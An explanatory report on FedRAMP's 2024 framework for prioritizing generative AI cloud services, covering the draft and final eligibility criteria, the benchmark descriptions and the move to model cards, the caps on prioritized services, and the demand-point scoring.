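# FedRAMP's Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework: the January 2024 draft, the comments and the final version of June 2024

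## What is FedRAMP, and why was it told to review generative AI first?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the US government program that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. A cloud service is software or computing capacity that a company runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program. In 2024 FedRAMP wrote the Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework, a set of rules for moving certain new kinds of service up its review queue. FedRAMP started with generative AI, meaning software that produces text, code or images on request, because President Biden had ordered GSA in October 2023 to do so.

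The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created FedRAMP in 2011, and Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022. Under FedRAMP, agencies can share one security review of a product instead of each repeating it.

### What an authorization is

An authorization is the decision that a cloud service meets FedRAMP's security requirements. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), a memo from the then director of OMB to the heads of agencies, requires agencies to presume that an authorized service's security assessment is good enough for them too, up to the level of sensitivity that the assessment covered. FedRAMP uses three levels (low, moderate and high), which reflect how much damage a breach or an outage could do. An agency can set the presumption aside if it has a demonstrable need for stricter security or finds the paperwork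 seriously deficient. Each agency still signs its own authority to operate, which is permission to run the service, but it can reuse existing documents. Young wrote that an authorization is "not an endorsement of a product or service."

An authorization is valuable to a company because agencies can reuse it. In *Cloud Security* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, counted 300 authorized services in April 2023 and another 92 on their way to authorization. It also counted 1,478 uses of authorizations across the 24 major agencies, up from 926 in July 2019. OMB requires agencies to use FedRAMP, so a company without an authorization has a hard time selling cloud services to the government. But nine agencies told OMB that in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023 they were using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized.

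Four parties do most of the work. The cloud provider builds its service to the requirements and writes the security documents. The provider also hires an independent assessor to test the service and report on it. A sponsoring agency, usually one that wants to use the service, reviews the evidence and accepts the risk of being the first agency to use it. The program office at GSA writes the templates, manages the process from day to day and reviews the results.

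### Two routes, and what companies disliked about them

In early 2024 a provider could get a service authorized in two ways. On the agency route, it found a sponsoring agency and held a kick-off meeting with that agency and the program office. The assessor then did a full security assessment, and the provider wrote a plan to fix the weaknesses found. The agency reviewed the package and signed an authority to operate. The program office then did its own review and, if the provider dealt with any remaining problems, listed the service as authorized.

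The other route ran through the Joint Authorization Board (JAB), made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. It needed no sponsor, but providers had to compete for a place. They submitted business cases, and the JAB chose among them by criteria such as how widely agencies already used the service. A provider that was chosen had to pass a preliminary readiness assessment, which was optional on the agency route, before the full assessment and the JAB's own in-depth review. Everyone else had to find a sponsor. So FedRAMP was already ranking services by demand before 2024. The new framework added a preference for particular kinds of technology.

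Companies complained about both routes. GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 providers, 11 of which answered. Eight providers estimated their costs, at between $300,000 and $3.7 million. These estimates are hard to compare because providers counted different things. One figure of about $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Much of the expense came from adapting products that companies had built for commercial customers. For example, two providers had to change how their services encrypted data. Sponsoring agencies also paid, and their estimates ranged from about $12,000 to $706,000 for a single service.

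That helps explain why four providers told GAO that they struggled to find a sponsor. Some had met agencies that wanted the service but not the cost of sponsoring it. Five providers described slow responses, including one that asked the JAB for news of its application and heard nothing for several months. Officials at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services also criticized the program office for late reviews after the agency had already signed. Agencies in turn blamed providers for arriving with incomplete documents and little grasp of the process. GAO cautioned that these answers reflect only the experience of the organizations it asked, so they don't establish how common the problems were.

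### The executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 10.1(f) covers generative AI inside the government. Its first paragraph discourages agencies from broadly banning the technology. Agencies should instead give their staff access to secure and reliable generative AI, at least for experiments and routine work that carries little risk to the public. Agencies are supposed to buy cloud services that FedRAMP has authorized, so they could do little with that advice unless FedRAMP authorized some generative AI.

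The second paragraph dealt with the queue. Biden gave the head of GSA 90 days to develop and issue a framework for prioritizing "critical and emerging technologies" in the FedRAMP process. GSA was to coordinate with OMB and consult the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, a body with members from agencies and industry. The framework had to start with services whose primary purpose was to provide one of these:

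- chat interfaces based on large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots
- tools that generate and debug code
- application programming interfaces (APIs) associated with such products, through which other software can call on the AI directly
- image generators that work from a prompt

The framework was to apply for at least two years from its date of issue. Biden's order did not last that long, as a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) refers to it as already revoked. Biden also encouraged, but did not require, agencies' own security officials to put generative AI first when they granted authorities to operate, and only GSA had a deadline.

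### From draft to final version

The 90-day deadline was January 28, 2024. GSA's draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) is dated January 26, two days earlier. But FedRAMP marked the draft "pre-decisional" and asked for public comments by March 11. Biden had ordered a framework, so on a strict reading a draft did not meet the order. The final version followed on June 27, about five months after the deadline.

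GSA put specific questions to commenters. Edwards (2024), in *GSA Solicits Comments on Draft FedRAMP Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, listed several of them:

- How can FedRAMP best judge whether an emerging technology is the "primary purpose" of a service?
- How should it structure the use of benchmarks (standard tests that give AI models comparable scores) so that they settle only whether a service is eligible?
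- Who should decide which benchmark to adopt?
- Does GSA need to publish more about which benchmarks suit which uses of AI?

Three of these four concern benchmarks, which GSA officials knew were the weak part. In an interview during the comment period for Federal News Network's *GSA's emerging tech framework is a priority setter for AI*, Eric Mill, GSA's director of cloud strategy, said the main question was whether GSA was measuring the right thing. He argued that any system of priorities involves a hard choice somewhere, and that people should at least be able to see why GSA had made it.

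GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), the post that announced the final version, reports that more than 200 comments came in. In that version, GSA replaced the benchmarks with a different test of eligibility.

### What priority meant

Priority gave a service an earlier place in FedRAMP's queue. FedRAMP expected this to shorten the wait before a review began, but expected the review itself to take about as long as that of any similar service at the same level. The security requirements stayed the same, and the framework applied to the existing routes without adding a new one. A provider that applied for priority and did not qualify kept its place in the ordinary queue.

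GSA said in June that prioritized services would go through the normal process with an accelerated start. Some other descriptions of the framework implied a greater advantage. FedRAMP's draft referred to an "accelerated review" and to access to "skip the line", and Nextgov's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024) reported that FedRAMP would "fast track" the chosen providers. It is hard to tell how much time prioritization would save, because the draft doesn't estimate the ordinary wait.

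The benefit of priority seems narrow compared with the complaints that GAO had collected. Under the draft, a provider could ask for priority early, but FedRAMP would begin to evaluate the request only after the provider had submitted its security package, worked through an assessment with its assessor, held an intake meeting with the program office and agreed on a route. By then, the provider had probably paid for most of the expensive parts of an authorization. Priority could help with a slow program office, which was a real grievance, but it did not reduce the cost of rebuilding a product or help a provider find a sponsor.

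FedRAMP also could not make the other parties work faster. In June, FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) repeated the draft's statement that priority governs how FedRAMP organizes its own work, and that sponsoring agencies still set their own priorities. For the whole process to go faster, agencies, assessors and providers would each have to prioritize the service themselves.

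Moving AI services forward in the queue would also move others back. Mill acknowledged to Federal News Network that a rush of AI applications could lengthen the wait for ordinary cloud services, and said GSA was intent on avoiding that. To reduce this risk, the draft limited how many AI services could get priority. Mill also defended setting priorities, saying FedRAMP is "not just a first in, first out program" and should direct its effort toward the government's strategic goals. In its roadmap for 2024 and 2025, FedRAMP (2024) likewise committed to defining those goals and putting the program's resources behind them.

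Giving a service priority also did not mean that FedRAMP had judged how well its AI worked. FedRAMP's review covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data: whether the wrong people can read it, whether anyone can tamper with it, and whether the agency can get at it when needed. A chatbot could meet all of these requirements and still give bad answers. FedRAMP left each agency to judge whether a product worked well and suited its needs, and advised agencies to consult their chief AI officers before deploying generative AI. The draft used benchmark scores only to establish that a service belonged to one of the prioritized types.

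### How a technology gets onto the list

Biden's order made generative AI the first technology to be prioritized. FedRAMP designed a procedure for choosing later ones, which it set out in the January draft and planned to run at least once a year. None of the changes that GSA announced in June affected this procedure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Finalizes Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* describes the final version as close to the draft, with one key change, which was to the eligibility test.

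The procedure starts when two councils, one of agencies' chief information officers and one of their chief information security officers, nominate technologies that agencies need. The councils can draw on other groups, such as the council of chief AI officers.

The program office then turns the nominations into a short proposal, in consultation with OMB. It must assess whether industry, assessors and security specialists understand the technology well enough to review it soundly. It must also consider whether it has the expertise or could acquire it, whether it has the staff, and how the extra reviews would affect its budget. The office can also recommend dropping a technology that is already on the list. It puts its findings into an impact assessment for the FedRAMP Board. The target for this step is one week, with a limit of two.

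The Board makes the decision, on the same timetable. Its members are federal technology leaders appointed by OMB. Congress created the Board to replace the JAB, which examined and authorized individual services. The Board instead sets requirements and priorities, and Young did not expect it to take part in approving individual packages.

After the Board's approval, the program office would write the eligibility criteria and the application form for the new technology. It would also check whether any services already in its files now qualified for an earlier place. FedRAMP allowed two to three months for this. Based on the targets for each step, a technology would take about two and a half months to get from the office's proposal to an open application form, or about four months if every step took the maximum time. The councils' nominations had no time limit. The Board could call an extra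 round between the annual ones, and it could remove a technology at any time. A technology would also be removed automatically once FedRAMP had authorized enough services of that type.

The Board never reviewed the choice of generative AI. When FedRAMP published the draft, OMB had not yet assembled the Board, and Biden's order had already named the products. The program office therefore planned to adopt the order's list and finish the eligibility criteria itself, without presenting either to the Board. With a 90-day deadline and no Board to ask, the office seems to have had little choice. But the first round therefore used only half of the framework. FedRAMP would learn how to sort applications from AI companies, but not whether the councils and the Board could choose a technology well.

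Later choices could rest on the July 2024 memo as well as the executive order. In the memo, Young gave GSA a standing instruction to develop criteria for prioritizing cloud services, in consultation with the Board and the council of chief information officers. The criteria were to favor services that agencies were asking for and critical or emerging technologies that agencies might otherwise be unable to get.

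## Which AI services could qualify?

For the first round, FedRAMP had to turn the executive order's short list of products into specific criteria. In an appendix to the January 2024 draft, it proposed that a service would have to offer a listed capability (such as a chat interface), have generative AI as its main purpose, run on a large and fairly recent model, and score well on a standard test. In June, FedRAMP dropped the test score requirement, added a capability and set a condition on the use of government data.

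### The draft's definitions

FedRAMP defined generative AI as AI models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic text, images, video, audio or other digital content.

A qualifying service also had to use a foundation model. FedRAMP defined this as a model trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision, which means the model learns from the data without people labeling it first. The model also had to work across a wide range of contexts and contain at least "tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts. FedRAMP added that these models would generally have come out after September 2022.

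FedRAMP gave no reason for the date or the size. September 2022 is about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the date may have been meant to pick out the models of the recent boom, and the word "generally" left room for exceptions. The size requirement is harder to defend, because a smaller model can beat a much larger one. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained further on answering questions. It got 48.9% of the answers right, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 43.9%. The smaller model probably falls short of "tens of billions", though FedRAMP gave no exact figure. The size requirement also fits poorly with FedRAMP's statement in the same appendix that the technical approach mattered less than whether the AI produced accurate output.

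The draft had three capabilities, each with a short technical description:

- A chat interface had to work out what a user meant by an open-ended request and give an appropriate answer in text.
- A code tool had to recognize the programming language, write complete functions on request and debug code. It could also translate code into another language or explain its output, but didn't have to.
- An image generator had to use neural networks to make new images or videos from text or a photograph. Editing an uploaded image was optional.

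A person could use the service directly, or other software could use it through an API. The list of capabilities was narrower than the definition of generative AI, so a service that produced only speech or music would count as generative AI but could not apply under any listed capability.

### The primary-purpose test

FedRAMP took the executive order's phrase "primary purpose" to mean that the service's core features let end users or developers interact with generative AI. If the AI was part of a broader product, the provider "may not receive prioritization". FedRAMP didn't clarify whether this meant that such a provider might miss out or that it was barred.

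Suppose a company sells a stand-alone chatbot that answers agency staff's questions using a language model with 70 billion parameters, released in 2023. The chatbot easily passes the primary-purpose test because its only use is talking to the model. The model is large enough and recent enough, and the product matches the description of a chat interface. Under the draft, the company would then have needed only a good enough benchmark score and evidence of demand from agencies.

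The company might also put the same model into an office suite with email, spreadsheets and a word processor, where a sidebar assistant drafts letters and summarizes long threads. The model would still qualify and the assistant would still be a chat interface. But the suite might not qualify, even if its assistant gave the same answers as the chatbot, because most people buy an office suite to write documents and send email.

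The company might be able to get around this by submitting the assistant as a separate cloud service. Its case would be much like the chatbot's if the assistant ran on its own and had its own security package, but weaker if it worked only inside the suite. Code tools raise the same difficulty, because programmers often use them inside a code editor. GSA had asked commenters for help with this, but FedRAMP offered no measure for such cases, for example the share of users who use the AI features.

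FedRAMP planned to prioritize only a few services, and without a test like this one, any large software product with a new AI feature could have competed for a place. The drawback is that an agency might get more from an assistant inside software its staff already use than from a separate chatbot.

In these cases, the provider would describe its use of generative AI in no more than a page and attest that it met the criteria. A statement from its independent assessor was optional. The FedRAMP program office aimed to decide within a week, or two at most.

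### The benchmark test

The draft's last test of the technology was a benchmark score. The provider had to name at least one benchmark, show how its score compared with FedRAMP's threshold, and explain why the benchmark was relevant to the product's use. FedRAMP planned to set each threshold at the top quartile of a public leaderboard, as the leaderboard stood when the final framework came out. It could update the thresholds later. These are the benchmarks it listed, with its own descriptions:

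| Benchmark | Capability | FedRAMP's description | Creator, according to FedRAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande | Chat | Common sense reasoning | Allen Institute for AI |
| ARC challenge | Chat | Common sense and scientific reasoning, knowledge-based question answering | Allen Institute for AI |
| HellaSwag | Chat | Sentence completion | Allen Institute for AI |
| OpenBookQA | Chat | Reading comprehension, question answering | Allen Institute for AI |
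| MMLU | Chat | Reading comprehension, question answering | Allen Institute for AI |
| HumanEval | Chat, code | Scientific reasoning, knowledge-based question answering | OpenAI |
| MBPP | Chat, code | Programming language understanding, code generation | Google Research |
| CLIPScore | Images | Alignment of text and images | Allen Institute for AI |
| X-IQE | Images | Quality of "image quality enhancers" | University of Waterloo |

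FedRAMP wanted the scores only to determine eligibility, but a top-quartile threshold measures quality. It would exclude three-quarters of the models on a language model leaderboard, even though all of them are language models.

A benchmark also measures a model rather than the service that FedRAMP authorizes. The chatbot and the office suite in the examples above run on the same model, so they would have the same MMLU score. The score couldn't help FedRAMP decide whether generative AI was a product's main purpose, which was the question it found hardest.

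FedRAMP didn't specify how many attempts a provider could count on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The number of attempts can greatly affect the score. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. FedRAMP was more specific about MMLU and MBPP, setting the number of worked examples the model sees before each question at five for MMLU and three for MBPP.

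For scores on both coding tests, FedRAMP pointed to the leaderboard of a project called EvalPlus. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), the paper that introduced EvalPlus, shows that HumanEval's original tests miss a lot of wrong code. When the EvalPlus team added about 80 times as many test cases, the share of problems that models solved fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts counted. Two open coding models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original HumanEval beat it on the extended version. FedRAMP listed "HumanEval" without specifying the version, and the choice of version could decide whether a model near the threshold meets it.

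FedRAMP wrote that providers should generally choose benchmarks with which they had no affiliation. A provider that had helped design or develop its chosen benchmark had to disclose this and explain the choice. This would have been awkward for code tools, since the only two benchmarks came from OpenAI and Google, which both sell AI models. The draft application form was stricter than the appendix, as it asked for at least one "third-party benchmark".

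### Errors in the benchmark descriptions

Several of the descriptions in FedRAMP's tables don't match the papers behind the benchmarks. The clearest case is HumanEval, a coding test that FedRAMP described as a test of scientific reasoning and knowledge-based question answering. The model writes a Python function from a short description, and a computer runs the function against an average of 7.7 checks per problem. In the HumanEval paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that the problems test language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms and simple mathematics, and compared some of them to easy interview questions for software jobs.

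MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Hendrycks and colleagues built it because they thought existing tests relied too much on easy topics or on reading comprehension, yet FedRAMP labeled it as reading comprehension. Its creators worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other universities, not at the Allen Institute for AI.

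OpenBookQA has the same label, which doesn't fit it either. In a reading comprehension test, the answer is in the passage. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), which introduced OpenBookQA, distinguishes it from such tests because the model has to combine a given science fact with something it already knows. To answer the title's question, the model needs the fact that metals conduct electricity and the common knowledge that a suit of armor is made of metal. FedRAMP's link for this benchmark led to a different paper, *Careful Selection of Knowledge to solve Open Book Question Answering* (Banerjee, Pal and colleagues, 2019), in which a team at Arizona State University describes its own method for answering the questions.

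*CLIPScore* (2021) introduced a way to score how well a caption fits an image. FedRAMP's description of it is fair, because although an image generator works from text to image, the two still have to match. X-IQE, however, has nothing to do with image enhancers. Chen, Liu and Ding (2023), who worked in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, not at Waterloo, used a language model that can read images to rate AI-generated pictures for realism, fit with the prompt, and beauty. They also compared their ratings with those of human judges. On fit with the prompt, the correlation was 0.381 for X-IQE and 0.137 for CLIPScore, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The team that built X-IQE made this comparison, but even on its own figures neither measure tracked human judgment closely.

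Some of these look like copying errors. MMLU has the same description and creator as OpenBookQA, the row above it, and HumanEval's description repeats the end of the ARC challenge's. These errors wouldn't have changed anyone's score. But FedRAMP asked providers to justify their choice of benchmark by its relevance to the product, so a company with a chatbot for scientists could have picked HumanEval because of its description.

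### From benchmarks to model cards

Ryan Palmer, a senior technical and strategic adviser for FedRAMP at GSA, summarized the feedback in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools*. Palmer said people generally liked the benchmarks, but some asked how the scores related to the different ways agencies would use AI. For example, a model that does well on multiple-choice questions about law may not be good at summarizing an agency's case files. Palmer said the program office was looking for a standard way to explain which benchmarks suited which uses. The office dropped the benchmarks from the final version, although his comment had seemed to suggest that it would keep them and document them better.

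The office's main reason for the change was that AI was developing so fast that keeping the benchmarks relevant across many uses would have taken an impractical number of updates. Nextgov also attributed the change partly to a lack of adequate benchmarks.

The history of HellaSwag, one of the tests on FedRAMP's list, supports the office on this. The test describes an event and asks a model to choose the most likely next step. When Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) published *HellaSwag*, people got more than 95% of the questions right and the best models less than 48%. A little over a year later, Hendrycks and colleagues counted it among the tests on which models were nearing human level. Once most models score close to the maximum, very small differences decide which ones reach the top quartile. FedRAMP would have had to keep replacing tests as well as raising thresholds.

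Instead of a score, providers now had to submit public links to model cards, documents that describe an AI model's intended uses, main features and limits. FedRAMP wanted the cards to cover the uses a model is good for, the data behind it, how recent that data is, and any limitations, biases or risks, according to the final framework as quoted in *Federal Framework Prioritizes Emerging Tech for Government Use* (Wodecki, 2024). The program office would use the cards to check that the AI was of the type the provider advertised. FedRAMP also wanted agencies to have this information when they decided how to use a product.

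A model card suits the first of these purposes better than a benchmark does. It can establish that a model writes code or makes images without ranking it against others, and a developer can publish a new card with each new model, so FedRAMP has no thresholds to maintain. Model cards are also useful to agencies. If a card gives the date of the training data, for example, staff can see that the model may lack information about a regulation issued since then.

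But a model card, like a benchmark score, describes a model, so the chatbot and the office suite could submit the same one. FedRAMP would still have to judge the service's primary purpose from the provider's description. If the provider builds on another company's model, the card may not cover the filters, instructions or document search that the provider has added, and these can change the answers users get. The model's developer also writes the card. FedRAMP's review covers security, so it would not show whether the developer had been frank about the model's biases.

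The requirement that model cards be public could also exclude some companies. Wodecki noted that some keep theirs secret, and those companies would have to publish them or give up priority. For everyone else the new test was easier to pass, because a mediocre chat model can have a good model card. Priority among eligible services therefore depended mostly on agency demand.

### What else changed in the final version

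FedRAMP published the final framework as web pages, with the technology list on a separate page. The University of California, Santa Barbara hosts a list of fedramp.gov addresses that includes both pages, but a search found no readable copy of either. FedRAMP's June guidance for applicants has only the placeholder "<LINK>" where it should link to the list of capabilities. The final criteria are therefore known mainly from GSA's announcement and from journalists and lawyers who described or quoted the framework.

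This leaves some doubt about the draft's other criteria, including the minimum model size and the September 2022 date. The final version probably kept the primary-purpose test. *Summer Heat Ramping Up* (Bourne and Alvarado, 2024), a law firm's summary of that summer's FedRAMP news, describes the final framework as covering services whose primary purpose is a listed capability. But it also lists only three capabilities, as the draft did, so some of its wording may come from the draft.

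The final version added a fourth capability for general-purpose APIs, which developers use to build chat, code or image generation into other systems. The draft had counted services used through an API under one of the three original capabilities, so a company selling access to a language model would have competed for the same few places as a company selling a finished chatbot, perhaps one built on that model. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted GSA as explaining that a separate category let FedRAMP prioritize both kinds of service "without them competing against each other."

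An API can also be used more widely than a chatbot. GSA had in mind both agencies and other cloud providers, which could use a prioritized API to add AI to their own digital services and products. AI inside broader products could therefore benefit indirectly, even if the products themselves failed the primary-purpose test. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out, adding APIs broke one of FedRAMP's own rules, because the framework still set a limit of three capabilities at a time.

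The condition on government data concerned the provider's conduct rather than what its product did. GSA announced that a prioritized service could use government data for general AI training only if the agency opted in. Staff may paste drafts, personal details or internal figures into a chatbot, and a model trained on them could later reproduce some of them for another customer. The word "general" suggests that GSA was concerned with models that serve many customers, and that a model tuned for one agency's own use might fall outside the rule.

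GSA applied this condition only to services that FedRAMP prioritized under the framework, not to AI services that went through the ordinary queue. GSA didn't explain in its announcement how FedRAMP would check that providers complied. The idea outlasted the framework, as FedRAMP included a related protection for customer data in its 2025 criteria.

### Services that FedRAMP had already authorized

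Many companies that wanted to sell generative AI to agencies already had an authorized cloud service. If they wanted to add an AI service to that authorization, priority did not help them. They were to work with their authorizing official, the agency official who accepts the risk of using the service, and follow the significant change request process, according to the final framework as quoted by Federal News Network. That process is how a provider gets approval before making a major change to an authorized system.

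If a company adds a chatbot to a service that is already authorized, someone has to decide whether the risk is still acceptable, because the official approved the system without the chatbot. But the company isn't in the queue for a first authorization, so FedRAMP can't move it up.

In some ways this was the easier position, because a company with an authorized service already had at least one agency customer and didn't need to find a sponsor or assemble a complete security package from scratch. Still, it needed the government's approval in advance, and Bourne and Alvarado say that process caused unpredictability and delay. On July 10, 2024, two weeks after publishing the final framework, FedRAMP began a pilot that let providers make certain changes without advance approval and was intended to eventually replace the old process. For an already authorized office suite, that pilot may have mattered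 more than the prioritization framework.

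## How many services could get priority, and in what order?

A service that met the criteria could still fail to get priority, because FedRAMP limited the number of places. The January 2024 draft allowed nine, and the final version allowed up to twelve in the first round. Under the final rules, if too many providers applied, the places went to the services with the most demand from agencies, which FedRAMP measured with points.

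### The draft's limit of three

In the draft, FedRAMP planned to prioritize no more than three capabilities at a time, and no more than three services for each. All three were generative AI capabilities, namely chat interfaces, code tools and image generators. The FedRAMP Board could add another technology only after one of these was removed from the list.

The draft was inconsistent about when priority for a capability ended. Its summary ended priority once FedRAMP had prioritized three services, while the detailed rules required three authorizations. The difference mattered because an authorization can take years.

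Suppose five chatbots qualify. If FedRAMP counts prioritized services, three get priority and the other two stay in the ordinary queue. If it counts authorized services, all five can get priority, and more can join them until three are authorized. Nine would then be a target for authorizations, with no limit on how many services could get priority before it was reached.

If FedRAMP counted prioritized services, it was also unclear whether a place would reopen when a chosen provider withdrew or failed its review. If it counted authorized services, the three didn't need to have received priority. Under a literal reading, three chatbots authorized through the ordinary queue could have ended priority for chatbots before any prioritized one finished its review.

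GSA's Eric Mill described the limit to Federal News Network the same way the summary does. He said that once FedRAMP had prioritized three chatbot services, it would stop until it had reconsidered its priorities.

### Was three too few?

FedRAMP justified a low limit by arguing that priority loses its value if too many services have it. It wrote in the draft that a prioritization process "should exclude more candidates than it includes." A fixed number doesn't guarantee that, because if only two image generators applied, both would get places.

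Mill's defense was mostly about the other providers in the queue. He told Federal News Network that FedRAMP serves the entire cloud market and shouldn't concentrate on AI alone. The program was already seeing AI features in services on the market and in agency reviews, and expected more.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, submitted *BSA Comments on FedRAMP Emerging Tech Prioritization Framework* (2024) on March 11, the last day for comments. It is hard to tell how many commenters thought three services were too few, because FedRAMP collected comments through a form, according to LexBlog (2024), and GSA gave only a total in its June announcement. A search found no published comments from federal agencies, the customers the framework was supposed to help, so their views are mostly unknown.

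There is a good argument for a higher limit. The draft counted services regardless of security level. If the first three chatbots were all authorized at the low level, they would fill the places for chat, and an agency with more sensitive data would still have nothing suitable. Three products might also be too few to cover work as different as answering the public's questions and searching legal files.

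FedRAMP adviser Ryan Palmer, who summarized the comments for Federal News Network, said some people were concerned about the limits. He said the program office had tried to adjust them and make clear that they would be flexible, so FedRAMP could prioritize more generative AI services after the initial batch if agencies needed them. He added that "prioritization is not a blocker", meaning FedRAMP would still review services that did not get priority.

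Palmer was right that nobody lost access to a review, but other services could still have to wait longer for one. FedRAMP (2025) later reported that it had planned to complete only 50 authorizations in fiscal year 2025, while nearly 90 services were waiting. At that rate, a provider that would otherwise have been ahead of all twelve prioritized services might have waited about three months longer. This is a rough estimate, since reviews vary in length and some of the twelve might have been near the front anyway. With 40 prioritized services, the same calculation gives a delay of nearly ten months, which suggests that some limit was reasonable.

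### Twelve places and a fourth category

In the final version, FedRAMP kept three places for each capability but added a category for general-purpose APIs. Nextgov reported that up to three services in each of four categories could get priority, or twelve in all. GSA said it expected twelve "initially" and could increase that number in response to agency demand.

GSA didn't specify in its announcement how much demand would justify an increase, or who would decide. The framework's wording had become more flexible, though, because a capability would come off the list when a "target number" of services was available to agencies, according to the final text as quoted by Federal News Network. FedRAMP could change that target without rewriting the framework. Some of the draft's ambiguity remained, because the final text referred both to the number of services FedRAMP would prioritize and to the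 number available in the marketplace.

The same text still had a limit of three capabilities at a time, although FedRAMP had just opened applications for four. GSA's descriptions of the new API category don't quite reconcile the two numbers. GSA described the category as API offerings of "the above three capabilities," which could make APIs another way of delivering the original three, but it had also called the category "a separate capability" when it explained the change, as quoted by MeriTalk.

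A better explanation may be that the limit applied only to later choices. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which pointed out the conflict, described the limit as part of the governance process, through which the councils and the Board choose technologies. The program office had planned to skip that process for the first list and take it from Biden's order, which mentions APIs. But GSA didn't give this explanation in its announcement.

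The conflict made little difference to the first applicants, who had three more places to compete for, but it could have mattered more when FedRAMP wanted to add another technology. The list was meant for three capabilities and already had four, so FedRAMP would have had to remove two before it could add one.

FedRAMP also divided the places by capability. If applications for a capability exceeded its target, FedRAMP would choose the ones with the most demand. A score high enough for an image generator might therefore be too low for a chatbot, if more companies with government customers sold chatbots. FedRAMP's guidance for applicants has no rule for moving unused places between capabilities.

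### Two application windows a year

The draft had no application windows, and the program office aimed to decide on each request within a week or two. In the final version, FedRAMP opened two windows a year and evaluated each window's applications together after it closed. Anyone who applied between windows had to wait for the next one.

The first window ran from June 27 to August 31, 2024, and FedRAMP promised decisions by September 30. A provider that applied on the first day could wait three months for an answer, and one that missed the August deadline might wait several months to apply. The only benefit of priority was a shorter wait, and these delays could offset part of it.

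But the windows also let FedRAMP compare applicants. Under the draft, the program office was to check each service's eligibility, compare its demand score with those of services it had already approved for priority, and place it in the queue accordingly. If FedRAMP stopped after prioritizing three services, the first three eligible chatbots could have taken all the places for chat, even if a fourth with far more customers applied a month later. The demand scores would have determined only the order of those three. With windows, FedRAMP could also use the scores to choose which three services got priority.

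Companies still needed a completed security assessment before FedRAMP would consider them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. A company just starting its assessment in June would therefore have had little chance of making the August deadline.

### How the demand score worked

The final score had three parts, which FedRAMP set out in its June guidance:

| Type of demand | Points each | Minimum | Most that count | Most points available |
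| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current customers | 1 | 1 | No limit | No limit |
| Indirect customers | 0.5 | None | 4 | 2 |
| Potential customers | 0.25 | None | 8 | 2 |

A service needed at least 3 points, including at least one current customer, before the window closed. If C, I and P are the numbers of current, indirect and potential customers, the score is:

C + 0.5 × min(I, 4) + 0.25 × min(P, 8)

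Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, so a ninth potential customer adds nothing.

A current customer was a federal agency that already used the service or was willing to work with the provider to authorize it, so an agency could count before it had bought anything. FedRAMP counted each agency once, however many contracts it had, but treated parts of the same department as separate agencies. For example, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted as two customers, although both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services. A small trial in one agency earned the same point as a contract covering thousands of staff in another. Counting agencies rather than usage fits FedRAMP's purpose, because an authorization saves more work when more agencies reuse it.

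Indirect customers were cloud services that used the applicant's service and already had FedRAMP authorization. For instance, a company could list an authorized help-desk product that ran on its language model. FedRAMP would check the claim against the help-desk product's system diagrams. Resellers didn't count. The form also asked how many agencies had authorized the listed product, but the guidance doesn't make clear whether that number affected the points. In the official example, each indirect customer is worth half a point.

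Potential demand covered agencies and other public bodies that might adopt the service within 12 months of its authorization. Providers could show it in several ways:

- a response to an agency's request for information, proposals or quotations from the last 18 months
- federal customers who used a commercial or on-premise version and were interested in moving to the cloud service
- a sales plan based on agencies' needs and spending
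- use by state, local, tribal or territorial governments, or by federally funded research centers

Some of this evidence is weak. A company can answer a request for information even if the agency never buys anything, and it writes its own sales plan. FedRAMP could contact the people a provider named and ask for copies of its responses, but the low value and the limit of eight probably did more to discourage padding. Providers also couldn't count the same agency twice, so an agency that was already a customer and had also asked for a proposal counted only as a current customer.

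FedRAMP's own example has one current customer, two indirect customers and four potential ones:

1 + (2 × 0.5) + (4 × 0.25) = 3

This service just reaches the threshold. Elsewhere in the guidance, FedRAMP describes a provider that also submits seven forms, one each for a sponsor, two other agency customers and four responses to agencies' requests. If these all involve different agencies, the score is 3 + (4 × 0.25) = 4. The two extra agencies together add one point more than the two indirect customers in the first example.

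Other combinations show what the minimum and the limits do:

| Applicant | Current | Indirect | Potential | Score | Eligible on demand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three agencies and no other demand | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| One agency and the most potential demand | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| One agency and the most of everything else | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Six agencies and no other demand | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
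| No agency and the most of everything else | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | No |

Scores move in steps of a quarter point, so ties were likely. The guidance has no rule for breaking them, which could have been a problem if two services had tied for the last priority slot in a category.

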